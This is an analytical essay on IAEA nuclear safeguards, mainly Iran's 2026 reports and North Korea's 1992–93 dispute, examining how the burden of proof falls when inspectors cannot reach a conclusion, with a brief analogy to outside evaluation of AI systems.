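# When Nuclear Inspectors Cannot Reach a Conclusion: Who Bears the Doubt, and Whether AI Evaluation Should Follow

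## What the IAEA verifies and what it means to be unable to conclude

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. On 13 November 2026 it circulated a report on Iran in which it wrote that it "is not able to conclude" that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Diversion means moving nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes, and declared material is what Iran has reported to the IAEA. The IAEA was saying that its inspectors lack the evidence to give an assurance, not that Iran had diverted anything. The introduction to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text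 of the report, also notes that the document does not by itself prove diversion to weapons.

When inspectors cannot reach a conclusion, someone still has to bear the doubt. It may fall on the state, which could be penalized for something it never did, or on everyone else, who could be surprised by a hidden weapon.

### Treaty, agreement, inspection

The duty to let inspectors in goes back to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. The treaty recognises five parties as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and keeps the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. That right makes verification hard, because a plant that enriches uranium for power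 reactors can also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to establish what the state does with permitted machines, not just look for forbidden ones.

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. "Safeguards" means the whole system of accounts and inspections. The state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, then reports changes. Inspectors visit the facilities, count and measure the material, take samples, check seals and camera records, and compare what they find with the state's records and design drawings.

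Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location under it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026). In the months before that report, inspectors entered only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). These figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses.

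The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. That stock contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The glossary gives a planning figure of one to three weeks for turning a highly enriched uranium compound into finished metal weapon components, assuming the plants are ready and someone has already tested the process. For low-enriched uranium, the figure is three to twelve months. A year without inspection therefore exceeds the conversion time by much more for Iran's most enriched material than for its low-enriched uranium.

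The Additional Protocol is a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, mainly so that it can look for activities a state has not declared. The IAEA adopted the model text in 1997. A state that brings a protocol into force has to report on things outside the ordinary accounts, such as its uranium mines, and inspectors can ask for access to places where it has declared no nuclear material. Joining is voluntary. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force, although the IAEA's Board and the UN Security Council have passed resolutions calling on it to ratify. Iran applied the terms provisionally for some years and stopped in February 2021.

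Different bodies inspect, judge and punish. The Secretariat, made up of the Director General (currently Rafael Grossi) and his inspectors and analysts, verifies and reports but has no vote. The 35-state Board of Governors votes on whether a state has breached its agreement (called non-compliance) and whether to report the matter to the Security Council. Governments can impose their own sanctions, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, under Article 41 of the UN Charter.

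The Council has also made the lifting of pressure depend on the inspectors' work. In a resolution reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it decided that its earlier resolutions on Iran would end once it received a particular IAEA report. In the current dispute, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. In September 2026 it asked the Director General to report its resolutions to the Council, according to Tabnak's text of the November report. The inspectors who could not reach a conclusion do not decide the consequences at any point in this process.

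### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is incorrect if it contains something false, such as a drum of uranium that is not where the state says it is. It is incomplete if the state has left something out, even if everything in it is true.

For its first two decades under comprehensive agreements, the IAEA concentrated on correctness and checked declared facilities one by one. In 1991 it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had such an agreement in force. Over the next few years, the Board and member states affirmed that the IAEA had the right and the duty to verify completeness under existing agreements. A few states have since disputed this. But the standard agreement applies to "all" nuclear material in all peaceful activities, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit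 inspection to material that the state had reported.

The IAEA has a duty to verify that a country's declaration is complete, but it cannot do so with certainty. Correctness is easier to check because the declaration lists where inspectors should go and what they should find there. Measurement error may blur the result, but the task is finite. To confirm completeness, inspectors would have to show that there is no undeclared nuclear material anywhere in the country, which no number of visits can prove. Hans Blix, the Director General who oversaw the reforms after Iraq, told the Board that no safeguards system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance. In its glossary, the IAEA instead promises "credible assurances".

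Credible assurance comes from looking for the traces that a hidden programme would be likely to leave, in environmental samples, satellite images or gaps in the accounts, and not finding them. What such a search is worth depends on how likely it was to succeed. Take some invented numbers. An outside observer puts the chance of a hidden plant at one in ten, and believes that the inspectors would find four out of five such plants. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to about one in fifty. If they cannot search, it stays at one in ten. Taken on its own, then, an inability to conclude should leave the observer where he started, neither reassured nor newly alarmed. (Whether the *reason* for the missing search should alarm him is a different matter, and a more contentious one.)

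In 2003, IAEA inspectors searched Iraq with unusually wide powers from the Security Council and found no sign that it had revived its nuclear weapons programme. They told the Council so, while conceding that they could not prove a negative, and their finding was correct. This case is the best reply to critics who have argued that the IAEA should not try to prove a negative because nobody can.

### Three different things the inspectors cannot conclude

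In its reports on Iran, the IAEA makes three separate statements about what it is unable to do, and press accounts tend to conflate them. The Times of Israel's headline and a photo caption in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* both omit the word "declared", although both articles later quote the IAEA's sentence that includes it. The omission matters because each statement has its own cause and remedy.

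The November sentence is about declared material, so the inspectors know what they are looking for. They had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. But Iran has not reported what happened to it after the bombing, and inspectors have had no chance to check. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran by letter that without such reports and access it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. The remedy is at least easy to describe. Iran would report on the material, and inspectors would visit, measure it, and check whether their figures match Iran's.

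In the June report, the IAEA also wrote that it will not be in a position to give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" until Iran implements its Additional Protocol. Iran stopped applying the protocol more than four years before the bombing, so the bombing has little to do with this. The IAEA's policy is to withhold this assurance from every state without a protocol in force, including states that nobody suspects of anything, even if they open every declared building to inspectors.

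The remaining statement, about whether Iran's programme is "exclusively peaceful", differs from the other two because it rests on specific findings that inspectors want Iran to explain. In May 2025 the Director General reported several unresolved issues, including undeclared nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. The IAEA says it cannot give assurance that the programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to resolve them. This is also the most ambitious of the three assurances, because inspectors cannot measure the character of a programme the way they weigh uranium. They have to infer it, partly from how the state answers their questions.

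Iran could therefore resolve one of these inabilities without resolving the others. With full access to the bombed sites, inspectors would still learn little about undeclared material elsewhere in the country, and ratifying the protocol would not in itself explain what they found at the undeclared locations. The three also differ as evidence about the state. The lack of a protocol is very weak evidence on its own, and an unexplained finding is stronger. Missing access to declared material could mean almost anything until one knows the reason for it.

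The Board's wording does not closely match any of them. On 12 June 2025 it found that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material", without the word "declared". Israel's attacks began the next day. Until then, according to The Business Times, inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, so the vote cannot have been based on the loss of access that dominates the 2026 reports.

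### Two burdens

"Burden of proof" covers two burdens that can fall on different parties, so this report treats them separately. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence, explanations or access. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the question is still unresolved when someone has to decide.

Suppose an employee claims back a taxi fare. Company policy requires her to hand in the receipt, which is a burden of production. She does, but rain has made the amount unreadable, and the accounts office must settle the claim before it closes the month's books. If doubtful claims go unpaid, she also bears the burden of persuasion and loses the money, even if she is honest. If the company pays unless it has grounds to suspect her, the company bears that burden. It can choose either rule and still require receipts.

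Much of the burden of producing evidence in nuclear safeguards already lies with the state. Iran's agreement obliges it to provide accounting reports, design information and access, and inspectors can ask for these without suspecting anything. But the IAEA has duties too. In its June report, it describes the gap as its own inability to "discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at any declared site except Bushehr, and it also complains about what Iran has not supplied. Iran rejects the complaint. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

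Who bears the burden of persuasion is less clear. The definition of diversion shifts a small part of it to the state. Diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown," so inspectors who can show that material has left peaceful use need not also show that it went into a weapon, and a state gains nothing by keeping silent about the purpose. But the definition doesn't help when nobody can tell whether the material has left peaceful use at all, as with Iran's enriched uranium.

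When inspectors cannot reach a conclusion, always ruling against the state would punish innocent governments that cannot prove their innocence, but always ruling in its favor would make keeping inspectors out the best choice for any government with something to hide. Outside evaluators of AI systems face a similar choice when the developer controls what they may examine.

The question is therefore whether an inability to conclude shifts either burden onto the inspected state, and how. The agreement itself might shift it, if its terms let the Board act on doubt alone. Or the agreement might leave the burden of persuasion where it was, and the state might still be worse off because it no longer receives an assurance or because of what other governments infer when it denies inspectors access.

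## The treaty clauses that let the Board act without proof of diversion

In June 2025, the Board found that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This wording comes from *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 19 of the model, the Board can report a state to the Security Council without finding that it diverted anything. Other paragraphs give inspectors ways to settle the doubt before the Board makes such a report, and the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, determines what a report can lead to.

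### How a request for access becomes a demand

Paragraph 3 requires the IAEA and the state to "co-operate to facilitate the implementation of the safeguards". It does not specify particular acts, so a state could breach it by general obstruction even where no narrower rule covers what it did.

Inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed points in declared facilities and to the state's records. A special inspection, under paragraph 73, gives them access to other places or other information, or lets them come more often than the agreement normally allows. The IAEA can seek one when it considers that what the state has provided, including its explanations, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Inspectors therefore don't have to suspect diversion. It is enough that they cannot do their job with the information they have. (They can also use a special inspection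 to check a special report, which a state must file after an unusual event such as a possible loss of material.)

Under paragraph 77, the state and the IAEA must consult immediately, and inspectors can enter additional places only if the state agrees. If the two disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the matter, and either side can take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side has 30 days to choose an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose the third, so two months could pass before the tribunal hears the case. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that converting highly enriched uranium into weapon components takes much less time than that.

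Paragraph 18 lets the Board call on a state to take an action without delay if the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that material has not gone to weapons. The Board can do this whether or not a dispute is pending. It used these words about Iran in November 2022, according to an IAEA (2023) report.

These clauses don't let inspectors enter by force. A state that keeps inspectors out may simply be pursuing a disagreement through the channels in its agreement, but once the Board has made its demand, a state that still refuses is defying a decision that the agreement entitles the Board to make. In *IAEA safeguards*, John Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, counts both refusing a special inspection and failing to meet a paragraph 18 demand as refusals to cooperate with the agreement itself.

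### Reporting a state on doubt

Under paragraph 19, the Board examines the information that the Director General has reported to it. If it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to nuclear weapons, it "may make the reports" for which the Statute provides to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Most rules about wrongdoing start from a finding that someone did wrong, but the Board can make these reports without one, so a state cannot block them by pointing out that diversion has not been proved.

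The same paragraph places two duties on the Board. The first is to weigh how much assurance the inspectors' earlier work has given. A state whose stock the inspectors measured and sealed last month should therefore be in a better position than one whose stock they have never seen, even if they cannot complete this month's visit to either.

The Board must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide "any necessary reassurance". According to the negotiating history Carlson draws on, the drafters wanted to protect states from action over trivial matters unrelated to diversion. But according to the same history, a state that fails to use this opportunity gives the Board an additional ground to act.

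A state that disagrees with a Board finding has little recourse. It may take part in the Board's discussion, but it cannot take a paragraph 19 finding, or any action that follows from it, to arbitration, because paragraph 22 excludes both. The Board's 35 member governments therefore decide how much doubt is acceptable, without review by any tribunal under the agreement.

The IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, contains two further routes. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must then call on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to the same three audiences. A summary from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2023), extends this duty to "suspected or actual" non-compliance. The article does not use the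 word "suspected", so a Board that has only a suspicion has to rely on paragraph 19.

Under Article III.B.4, the IAEA must notify the Security Council if its work raises questions within the Council's competence. The article doesn't require a breach, so in principle the IAEA could bring an unresolved question to the Council without accusing the state of anything.

| Route | What it requires | Who decides | What may follow |
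|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection (paragraphs 73 and 77) | Information from the state that the IAEA considers inadequate, then consultation | The IAEA asks and the state agrees to further access; the Board or arbitrators settle disputes | Extra visits, or access to other places and information |
| Urgent demand (paragraph 18) | A report from the Director General, and an action that is "essential and urgent" for verification | The Board | The state must act without delay, even during a dispute |
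| Inability to verify (paragraph 19) | A finding that the IAEA cannot verify non-diversion, with regard for existing assurance and a chance for the state to reassure | The Board | The Board may report to IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and may use the other Article XII.C measures where they apply |
| Non-compliance (Article XII.C) | A breach that the Board finds to have occurred | Inspectors report, the Board finds | The Board must call for a remedy and must report; if the state does not correct the breach, it may lose IAEA assistance, equipment and membership rights |
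| Notification (Article III.B.4) | A question within the Security Council's competence | The IAEA, in practice through the Board | The Council learns of the question and may take it up |

The Board can make any of these decisions by a simple majority of the members present and voting. The Statute's own penalties consist mainly of withdrawing aid and equipment, so they are mild for a country that built its plants itself. Suspending a member's rights requires a persistent violation, a recommendation from the Board, and a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting at the General Conference. The serious consequence of a report is that it puts the matter before the Security Council.

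The Board also has no deadline for reporting non-compliance. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, when the resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA involved nearly all of these clauses in less than a year. Its safeguards agreement, whose article numbers match the model's paragraph numbers, entered into force in April 1992. In May it sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, which inspectors began to check. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea presented some plutonium and liquid waste at a nearly finished plant it called the Radiochemical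 Laboratory. It said both came from a single campaign in 1990 to reprocess (chemically separate) fuel from a small reactor.

Plutonium and waste from the same fuel carry matching traces of how long that fuel spent in the reactor. By July, inspectors had found that North Korea's plutonium and waste did not match each other and were inconsistent with a single reprocessing campaign. The plutonium was also inconsistent with the declared history of the fuel. One possible explanation was that North Korea had separated plutonium on other occasions and kept some of it. In January 1993, IAEA officials told the North Koreans that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". Any additional plutonium could have been anything from a laboratory trace to a large part of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

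Old waste could have settled the question by showing how many campaigns there had been. The IAEA had reason to believe that two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre held such waste. In September 1992, its officials briefly visited one of them, which looked like a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had a lower level they had not seen. North Korea refused another visit on the grounds that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on third-party information. The Director General replied that he had no interest in non-nuclear military matters, but that a military label could not exempt a site relevant to the agreement.

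On 9 February 1993, the Director General formally requested access to the two sites and to further records under Article 73(b). Two days of talks in Vienna made no meaningful progress. On 25 February, the Board decided that the access was essential and urgent, and asked for another report within a month. North Korea answered on 10 March that it was reserving its position on receiving inspectors, because of a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi-war" that its supreme commander had ordered. The Director General replied the same day that this could not impede the agreement. Two days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It remained bound by the treaty for another three months, the notice period for withdrawal.

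The Director General continued to offer talks, including on ways to protect military secrets during a visit, but warned that without access he would have to report non-compliance. On 31 March, he told the Board that North Korea was in breach of its duty to cooperate and of the articles on special inspections, urgent demands and ordinary "ad hoc" inspections. "As a result," he added, the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion.

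The next day, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It "further" found, under Article 19, that the IAEA was unable to verify non-diversion, and it reported both findings to the Security Council. The non-compliance it found was a refusal, which it could establish without knowing what lay under the building. It did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium.

The case also shows how the Board handled its two duties under Article 19. North Korea had plenty of opportunity to provide reassurance. The vote came almost nine months after the first inconsistencies and 51 days after the request for a special inspection. In its resolution, the Board noted that North Korea had not responded positively by the end of March. The resolution contains no explicit assessment of how much assurance earlier inspections had provided, only a general reference to rights and obligations under the agreement.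 The Board may have discussed this behind closed doors, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

The report did not end the uncertainty. In the preamble to its resolution of 11 May 1993, the UN Security Council (1993) recalled an April statement encouraging the IAEA to continue consulting North Korea. Ten years later, in a resolution published by the Acronym Institute, the Board still expressed "deep concern" that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material.

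### Whether paragraph 19 reverses the burden

The view that paragraph 19 makes a state guilty until it proves itself innocent is partly right. If the Board could report a state only after finding diversion, any unresolved doubt would protect the state, but paragraph 19 lets the Board send a report while that doubt remains. On the narrow question of whether the Board may report it, the state therefore bears part of the burden of persuasion.

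The Board's finding is about what the IAEA can verify, and it can be true of a state that has done nothing wrong. An IAEA explanatory booklet describes the clause as covering cases where the agency cannot verify non-diversion "owing to technical or other circumstances". A failed measuring system could presumably be enough. Unlike a presumption of guilt, paragraph 19 also doesn't dictate a result when the state offers no rebuttal. The Board "may" report, and it must first consider evidence in the state's favour and give the state a hearing.

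Carlson disputes the usual reading of "may". He argues that the drafters meant it to confirm a power, not to let the Board find non-compliance and then choose not to report it. On his account, an inability to verify can itself support a finding of non-compliance, which the Board must then report. If he is right, "may" offers much less protection than it seems to once the Board makes that finding.

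His evidence is a review of the negotiations, written by American participants for their government. They finished it in 1984, more than a decade after the Board approved the model, and it stayed classified until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Participants from other countries checked the review before it was final, and the IAEA's own records of the talks are not public. The review is therefore the best available evidence of what the drafters wanted, but one delegation's retrospective account is a weak basis for deciding the force of a single word.

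The passage Carlson quotes from it also does not quite support him. According to the passage, paragraph 19 is meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". That describes a power to report *without* such a finding, not a power to make one on thinner evidence. The Board's practice in 1993 fits the first description better. The Board listed non-compliance and inability to verify as separate findings, and it described its report as "required by" Article XII.C but only "in accordance with" Article 19. The distinction had no practical effect in North Korea's case, because the refusal was plain. It would matter a good deal to a state that could no longer give access through no fault of its own.

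Even Carlson writes that the Board cannot conclude that a state diverted material just because the Board does not know what the state did with it. He takes the standard for a finding of diversion to be the balance of probabilities, meaning that diversion has to be more likely than not. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the IAEA has to investigate it seriously.

The Board also does not need to infer diversion to act against a state that refuses access. Carlson thinks it reasonable to suspect that such a state may be hiding something, but his legal argument does not depend on this. He argues that refusing access frustrates the agreement and is therefore a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. Whether the refusal is in good faith matters, because a state with a real safety problem at a site can still meet its obligations by working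 with inspectors to find another way for them to get what they need.

### What counts as non-compliance

Neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines "non-compliance". Carlson counted six states that the Board had found in non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He refers readers to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert!* (2015) for a detailed discussion of these cases. Read literally, Article XII.C covers a failure to observe any condition of an agreement. In an earlier article, *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson rejects that reading because it would fill the Security Council's agenda with minor infractions. He would reserve the term for breaches that are or could be significant for proliferation, and leave the Board to judge each case.

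Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, worries more about what the Board does with that freedom. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) lists what he considers clear cases of non-compliance, including diversion, failure to declare material, undeclared production, obstruction of inspectors, and starting to build a nuclear facility without telling the IAEA. He does not list open questions or inconclusive surveillance. He thinks the Director General and the safeguards department should decide whether an accumulation of such problems justifies reporting the state to the Board.

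He then proposes a rule that would shift the burden further than the treaty text does. Whenever the Director General sends the Board a report on a particular state, separate from the annual safeguards report, the Board would treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly stated otherwise. This is in effect a rebuttable presumption, a default that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. A report that described an unresolved question would count against the state if the Director General left out a disclaimer.

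Goldschmidt anticipates that officials might respond by hiding serious problems in the less detailed annual report. He thinks they would not take the risk, because a hidden problem could later prove to be a sign of undeclared nuclear activities. He adds that a report to the Security Council need not harm the state. After Libya gave up its weapons programme, the Board found it in non-compliance in 2004 but reported it "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed its cooperation. The example is less reassuring than he suggests, because Libya had admitted everything, so its case is weak evidence of how the Council would treat a state that denied any wrongdoing.

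Carlson calls Goldschmidt's approach rigid. He argues that the Statute requires the Board to exercise judgement, and that judgement does not have to be political. But Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding where the circumstances do not warrant one, so the two disagree mainly about what the Board should assume when it has not yet decided.

Two cases test both views. In 2004, the Director General reported that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments. In 2005, he reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities over a long period. The Board expressed concern but found neither country in non-compliance. Goldschmidt regards both decisions as bad precedents and thinks politics played some part in the South Korean one. Carlson points out that neither country obstructed inspectors or seemed to intend production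 on a larger scale. South Korea had also come forward itself. The factors on Carlson's list separate these two cases from the others, but that is to be expected because he drew up the list after the Board had decided.

Under Carlson's own burden-shifting rule, inspectors must first show that a state failed to declare nuclear material or activities, or removed material from safeguards, and that this failure was significant and not clearly peaceful in purpose. The state must then show that it had no weapons purpose, which it can try to do by cooperating fully. South Korea and Egypt can be read as having met that burden. Carlson would treat refusing access as a breach in itself, whatever is inside. That would be his reply to the objection that the rule rewards a state for keeping inspectors out, since they cannot find undeclared material in places they never enter.

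Some lawyers would give the IAEA less authority than either of them. The negotiators of the Additional Protocol disputed whether many of the proposed measures needed new legal authority, and *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), published on the legal scholar Daniel Joyner's blog *Arms Control Law*, takes those debates as support for a narrower reading of the IAEA's powers under the standard agreement. If that reading confined the IAEA to declared material, the Board could not use paragraph 19 to act on doubts about undeclared plutonium. The paragraph's wording weighs strongly against such a limit, because it covers material "required to be safeguarded", which, as Carlson notes, means all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. The Board also applied Article 19 to the missing North Korean plutonium, which was undeclared if it existed, four years before the IAEA adopted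 the model protocol.

The blog also objects that, although the IAEA can judge whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, a breach of that agreement is not automatically a breach of the NPT. Article III.4 of the NPT requires states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) treats this obligation as the only legal link between the treaty and these agreements. Carlson disagrees because in Article III.1 states undertake to *accept* safeguards, and a state that signs an agreement and then shuts out the inspectors has not accepted them. His argument on Article III seems stronger. But he says only that noncompliance is "possibly" a breach of Article II, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and refusing to open a building does not establish that a state broke that promise.

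## How yearly conclusions are drawn and what a state loses without one

The Board never votes on most unresolved questions. The Secretariat deals with them once a year, when it decides what it can conclude about each state with a safeguards agreement. A state may receive a strong conclusion, a weaker one or none. For a single plant, one can calculate how likely inspectors would have been to notice a problem.

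### What a silent alarm is worth

A plant that handles plutonium takes stock at intervals, much as a shop does. Inspectors then work out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result would be zero if the instruments were perfect and nobody falsified the records. In practice, scales drift, samples vary, and some plutonium settles in pipes where nobody can weigh it, so even a plant run honestly may show a small shortfall in one period and a small surplus in the next.

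Inspectors need a rule for when a shortfall is too large to attribute to measurement error. They start by assuming that nothing is missing, in which case the results scatter around zero with a standard deviation, σ, that combines the errors of all the measurements. If those errors are normally distributed, an alarm set at 1.645σ will go off in 5% of the periods when nothing is missing.

The chance that the alarm catches a real loss depends on σ. Suppose someone has removed 8 kg of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. If σ is 2 kg, the alarm sounds when the measured loss exceeds 3.3 kg. The results now scatter around 8 kg instead of zero, so the alarm stays silent only if measurement error lowers the result by at least 4.7 kg. The chance of that is about 1%, so the test detects the loss about 99% of the time.

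If σ is 8 kg, the alarm sounds only when the measured loss exceeds 13.2 kg. An actual loss of 8 kg therefore triggers it only when measurement errors exaggerate the loss by more than 5.2 kg, which happens about 26% of the time. (For any loss L, the chance of an alarm is Φ(L/σ − 1.645), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given point.) Large plants are prone to this problem because errors tend to grow with the amount of material. If 800 kg of plutonium passes through between stocktakes, an overall uncertainty of 1% makes σ 8 kg.

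Both plants use the same test with the same false-alarm rate, but the absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence at the plant with the smaller error. If an observer first thought there was a 10% chance that 8 kg had gone, the absence of an alarm would lower that chance to about 0.11% at that plant, but only to 8% at the other.

The test assumes that nothing is missing, which puts the burden of persuasion on the inspectors. They could reverse the burden by assuming that 8 kg is missing and clearing the plant only if a loss that large would produce so low a result just 5% of the time. With σ at 2 kg, a plant with nothing missing would still pass 99% of the time. With σ at 8 kg, it would have to show a *surplus* of more than 5.2 kg, and would pass only 26% of the time. Who bears the burden therefore hardly matters unless measurement is poor, and in that case reversing it adds no evidence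 and mostly replaces missed diversions with false suspicion of honest operators.

An alarm does not prove diversion either, so inspectors measure again, check the books and look for material stuck in equipment. They also have evidence from seals and cameras, which does not depend on how accurately plutonium can be weighed. If these checks do not explain the shortfall, the IAEA may formally question the state about it, as it did with Iran over a discrepancy in uranium metal.

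All of these calculations need a figure for the closing stock. When inspectors cannot enter the plant to check that figure, they cannot complete the test, so the state neither passes nor fails.

### From one plant to a whole state

*Reaching Safeguards Conclusions* (Hibbs, Kuchinov, Rockwood and colleagues, 2020) lists the four numbers behind the IAEA's older, facility-by-facility checks: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. None of them helps detect material that a state never declared. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA acknowledged in its statement for 1991 that breaches "could occur without detection", particularly at undeclared facilities.

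A state evaluation group within the safeguards department now looks at each state as a whole. It gathers the state's accounting reports and facility designs, inspection results, satellite images, published research and information from other governments. It also works out the technically possible ways for the state to obtain material for a weapon.

One example in the paper is a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the resulting plutonium at another secret site. Ordinary inspections can look for missing uranium and misuse of the reactor. To find the secret sites, the group might have inspectors take environmental samples at research centres, study what the country's scientists publish, or ask to visit other places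 if an Additional Protocol allows it.

Some of this information will be inconsistent. A published experiment may be missing from the state's declaration, or a sample may contain particles that no declared activity would produce. The IAEA then asks the state to explain, and may visit or take more samples to test the explanation. According to its *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the IAEA must address such inconsistencies before it draws a conclusion. It must also have done enough verification work, evaluated all the relevant information it has about the state, and judged whether anything amounts to a safeguards concern.

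The group writes up its assessment and recommends a conclusion. Others in the department review it, and the director of the division that inspects that state must approve it. A departmental committee then makes a recommendation to the Director General, who reports the result to the Board in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.

No public calculation does for a whole country what the earlier one does for a single plant. For declared facilities, the IAEA measures its performance by the probability of detecting diversion within a set time. Hibbs and colleagues note that it would be useful to know what measures the agency uses for undeclared material. Until it publishes those measures, outsiders cannot tell whether a clean evaluation of a country is more like the plant where the test catches 99% of losses or the one where it catches 26%.

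### What the broader conclusion claims

The strongest result is the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA sets out the conditions in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The Secretariat must have completed its evaluation and found no indication that it judged would raise a proliferation concern.

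Finding no indications of a hidden programme supports the conclusion only if such a programme would probably have left signs that inspectors could detect. The wider search under an Additional Protocol makes that plausible.

The IAEA still looks for signs of undeclared activity in states without a protocol, and would report any it found. The search can therefore count against such a state, but even a clean result cannot earn it the broader conclusion. This seemingly unfair treatment follows from how much less inspectors can see in those states.

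The published conclusions sound more certain than the reasoning behind them. In a 2002 paper for the Board, the IAEA acknowledged that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. Hibbs and colleagues suggest repeating this in the yearly reports, and some early reports included a similar reservation.

A state without the broader conclusion can still receive the narrower one, that its *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. In its report for 2019, the IAEA drew this narrower conclusion for Syria. It also repeated its assessment that a destroyed building at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and noted that Syria had not answered its calls to cooperate. The narrower conclusion covered only what Syria had declared, so it did not show that Syria had declared everything it should have.

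Past breaches do not rule out the broader conclusion. For 2019, the IAEA drew it for Romania, which the Board had once found in non-compliance, and for South Korea, whose undeclared experiments had come before the Board in 2004. The agency had evidently resolved its questions about both.

### Who gets it

The table covers the states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

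| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agreements in force | 131 | 137 | 138 |
| Broader conclusion | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| Evaluation continuing, narrower conclusion only | 62 | 61 | 63 |

The 2024 figures come from the IAEA. The 2025 figures appear in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) and in a summary of the IAEA's yearly statement by El Balad, an Egyptian news site. The 2019 column includes Iran, which was then applying its protocol provisionally.

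The 2024 column is one state short. The missing state is probably Kyrgyzstan, which had an Additional Protocol but also an outdated small quantities protocol. A small quantities protocol suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. Under the original text, a country does not have to submit an initial inventory, and the IAEA cannot carry out ad hoc or special inspections there. The Board revised the text in 2005, but the revision applies only to countries that accept it.

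For 2019, the IAEA still drew the narrower conclusion for states with the old text, but it has since stopped drawing any conclusion for them. There were 32 such states at the end of 2019, 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to El Balad. These states are following terms that the IAEA once offered them, but those terms don't let it see enough to draw a conclusion, so a state can go without one even if nobody suspects it of anything. The falling number suggests that withholding a conclusion may encourage states to update the text, although the IAEA was also urging and helping them to do so.

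### What an open evaluation costs

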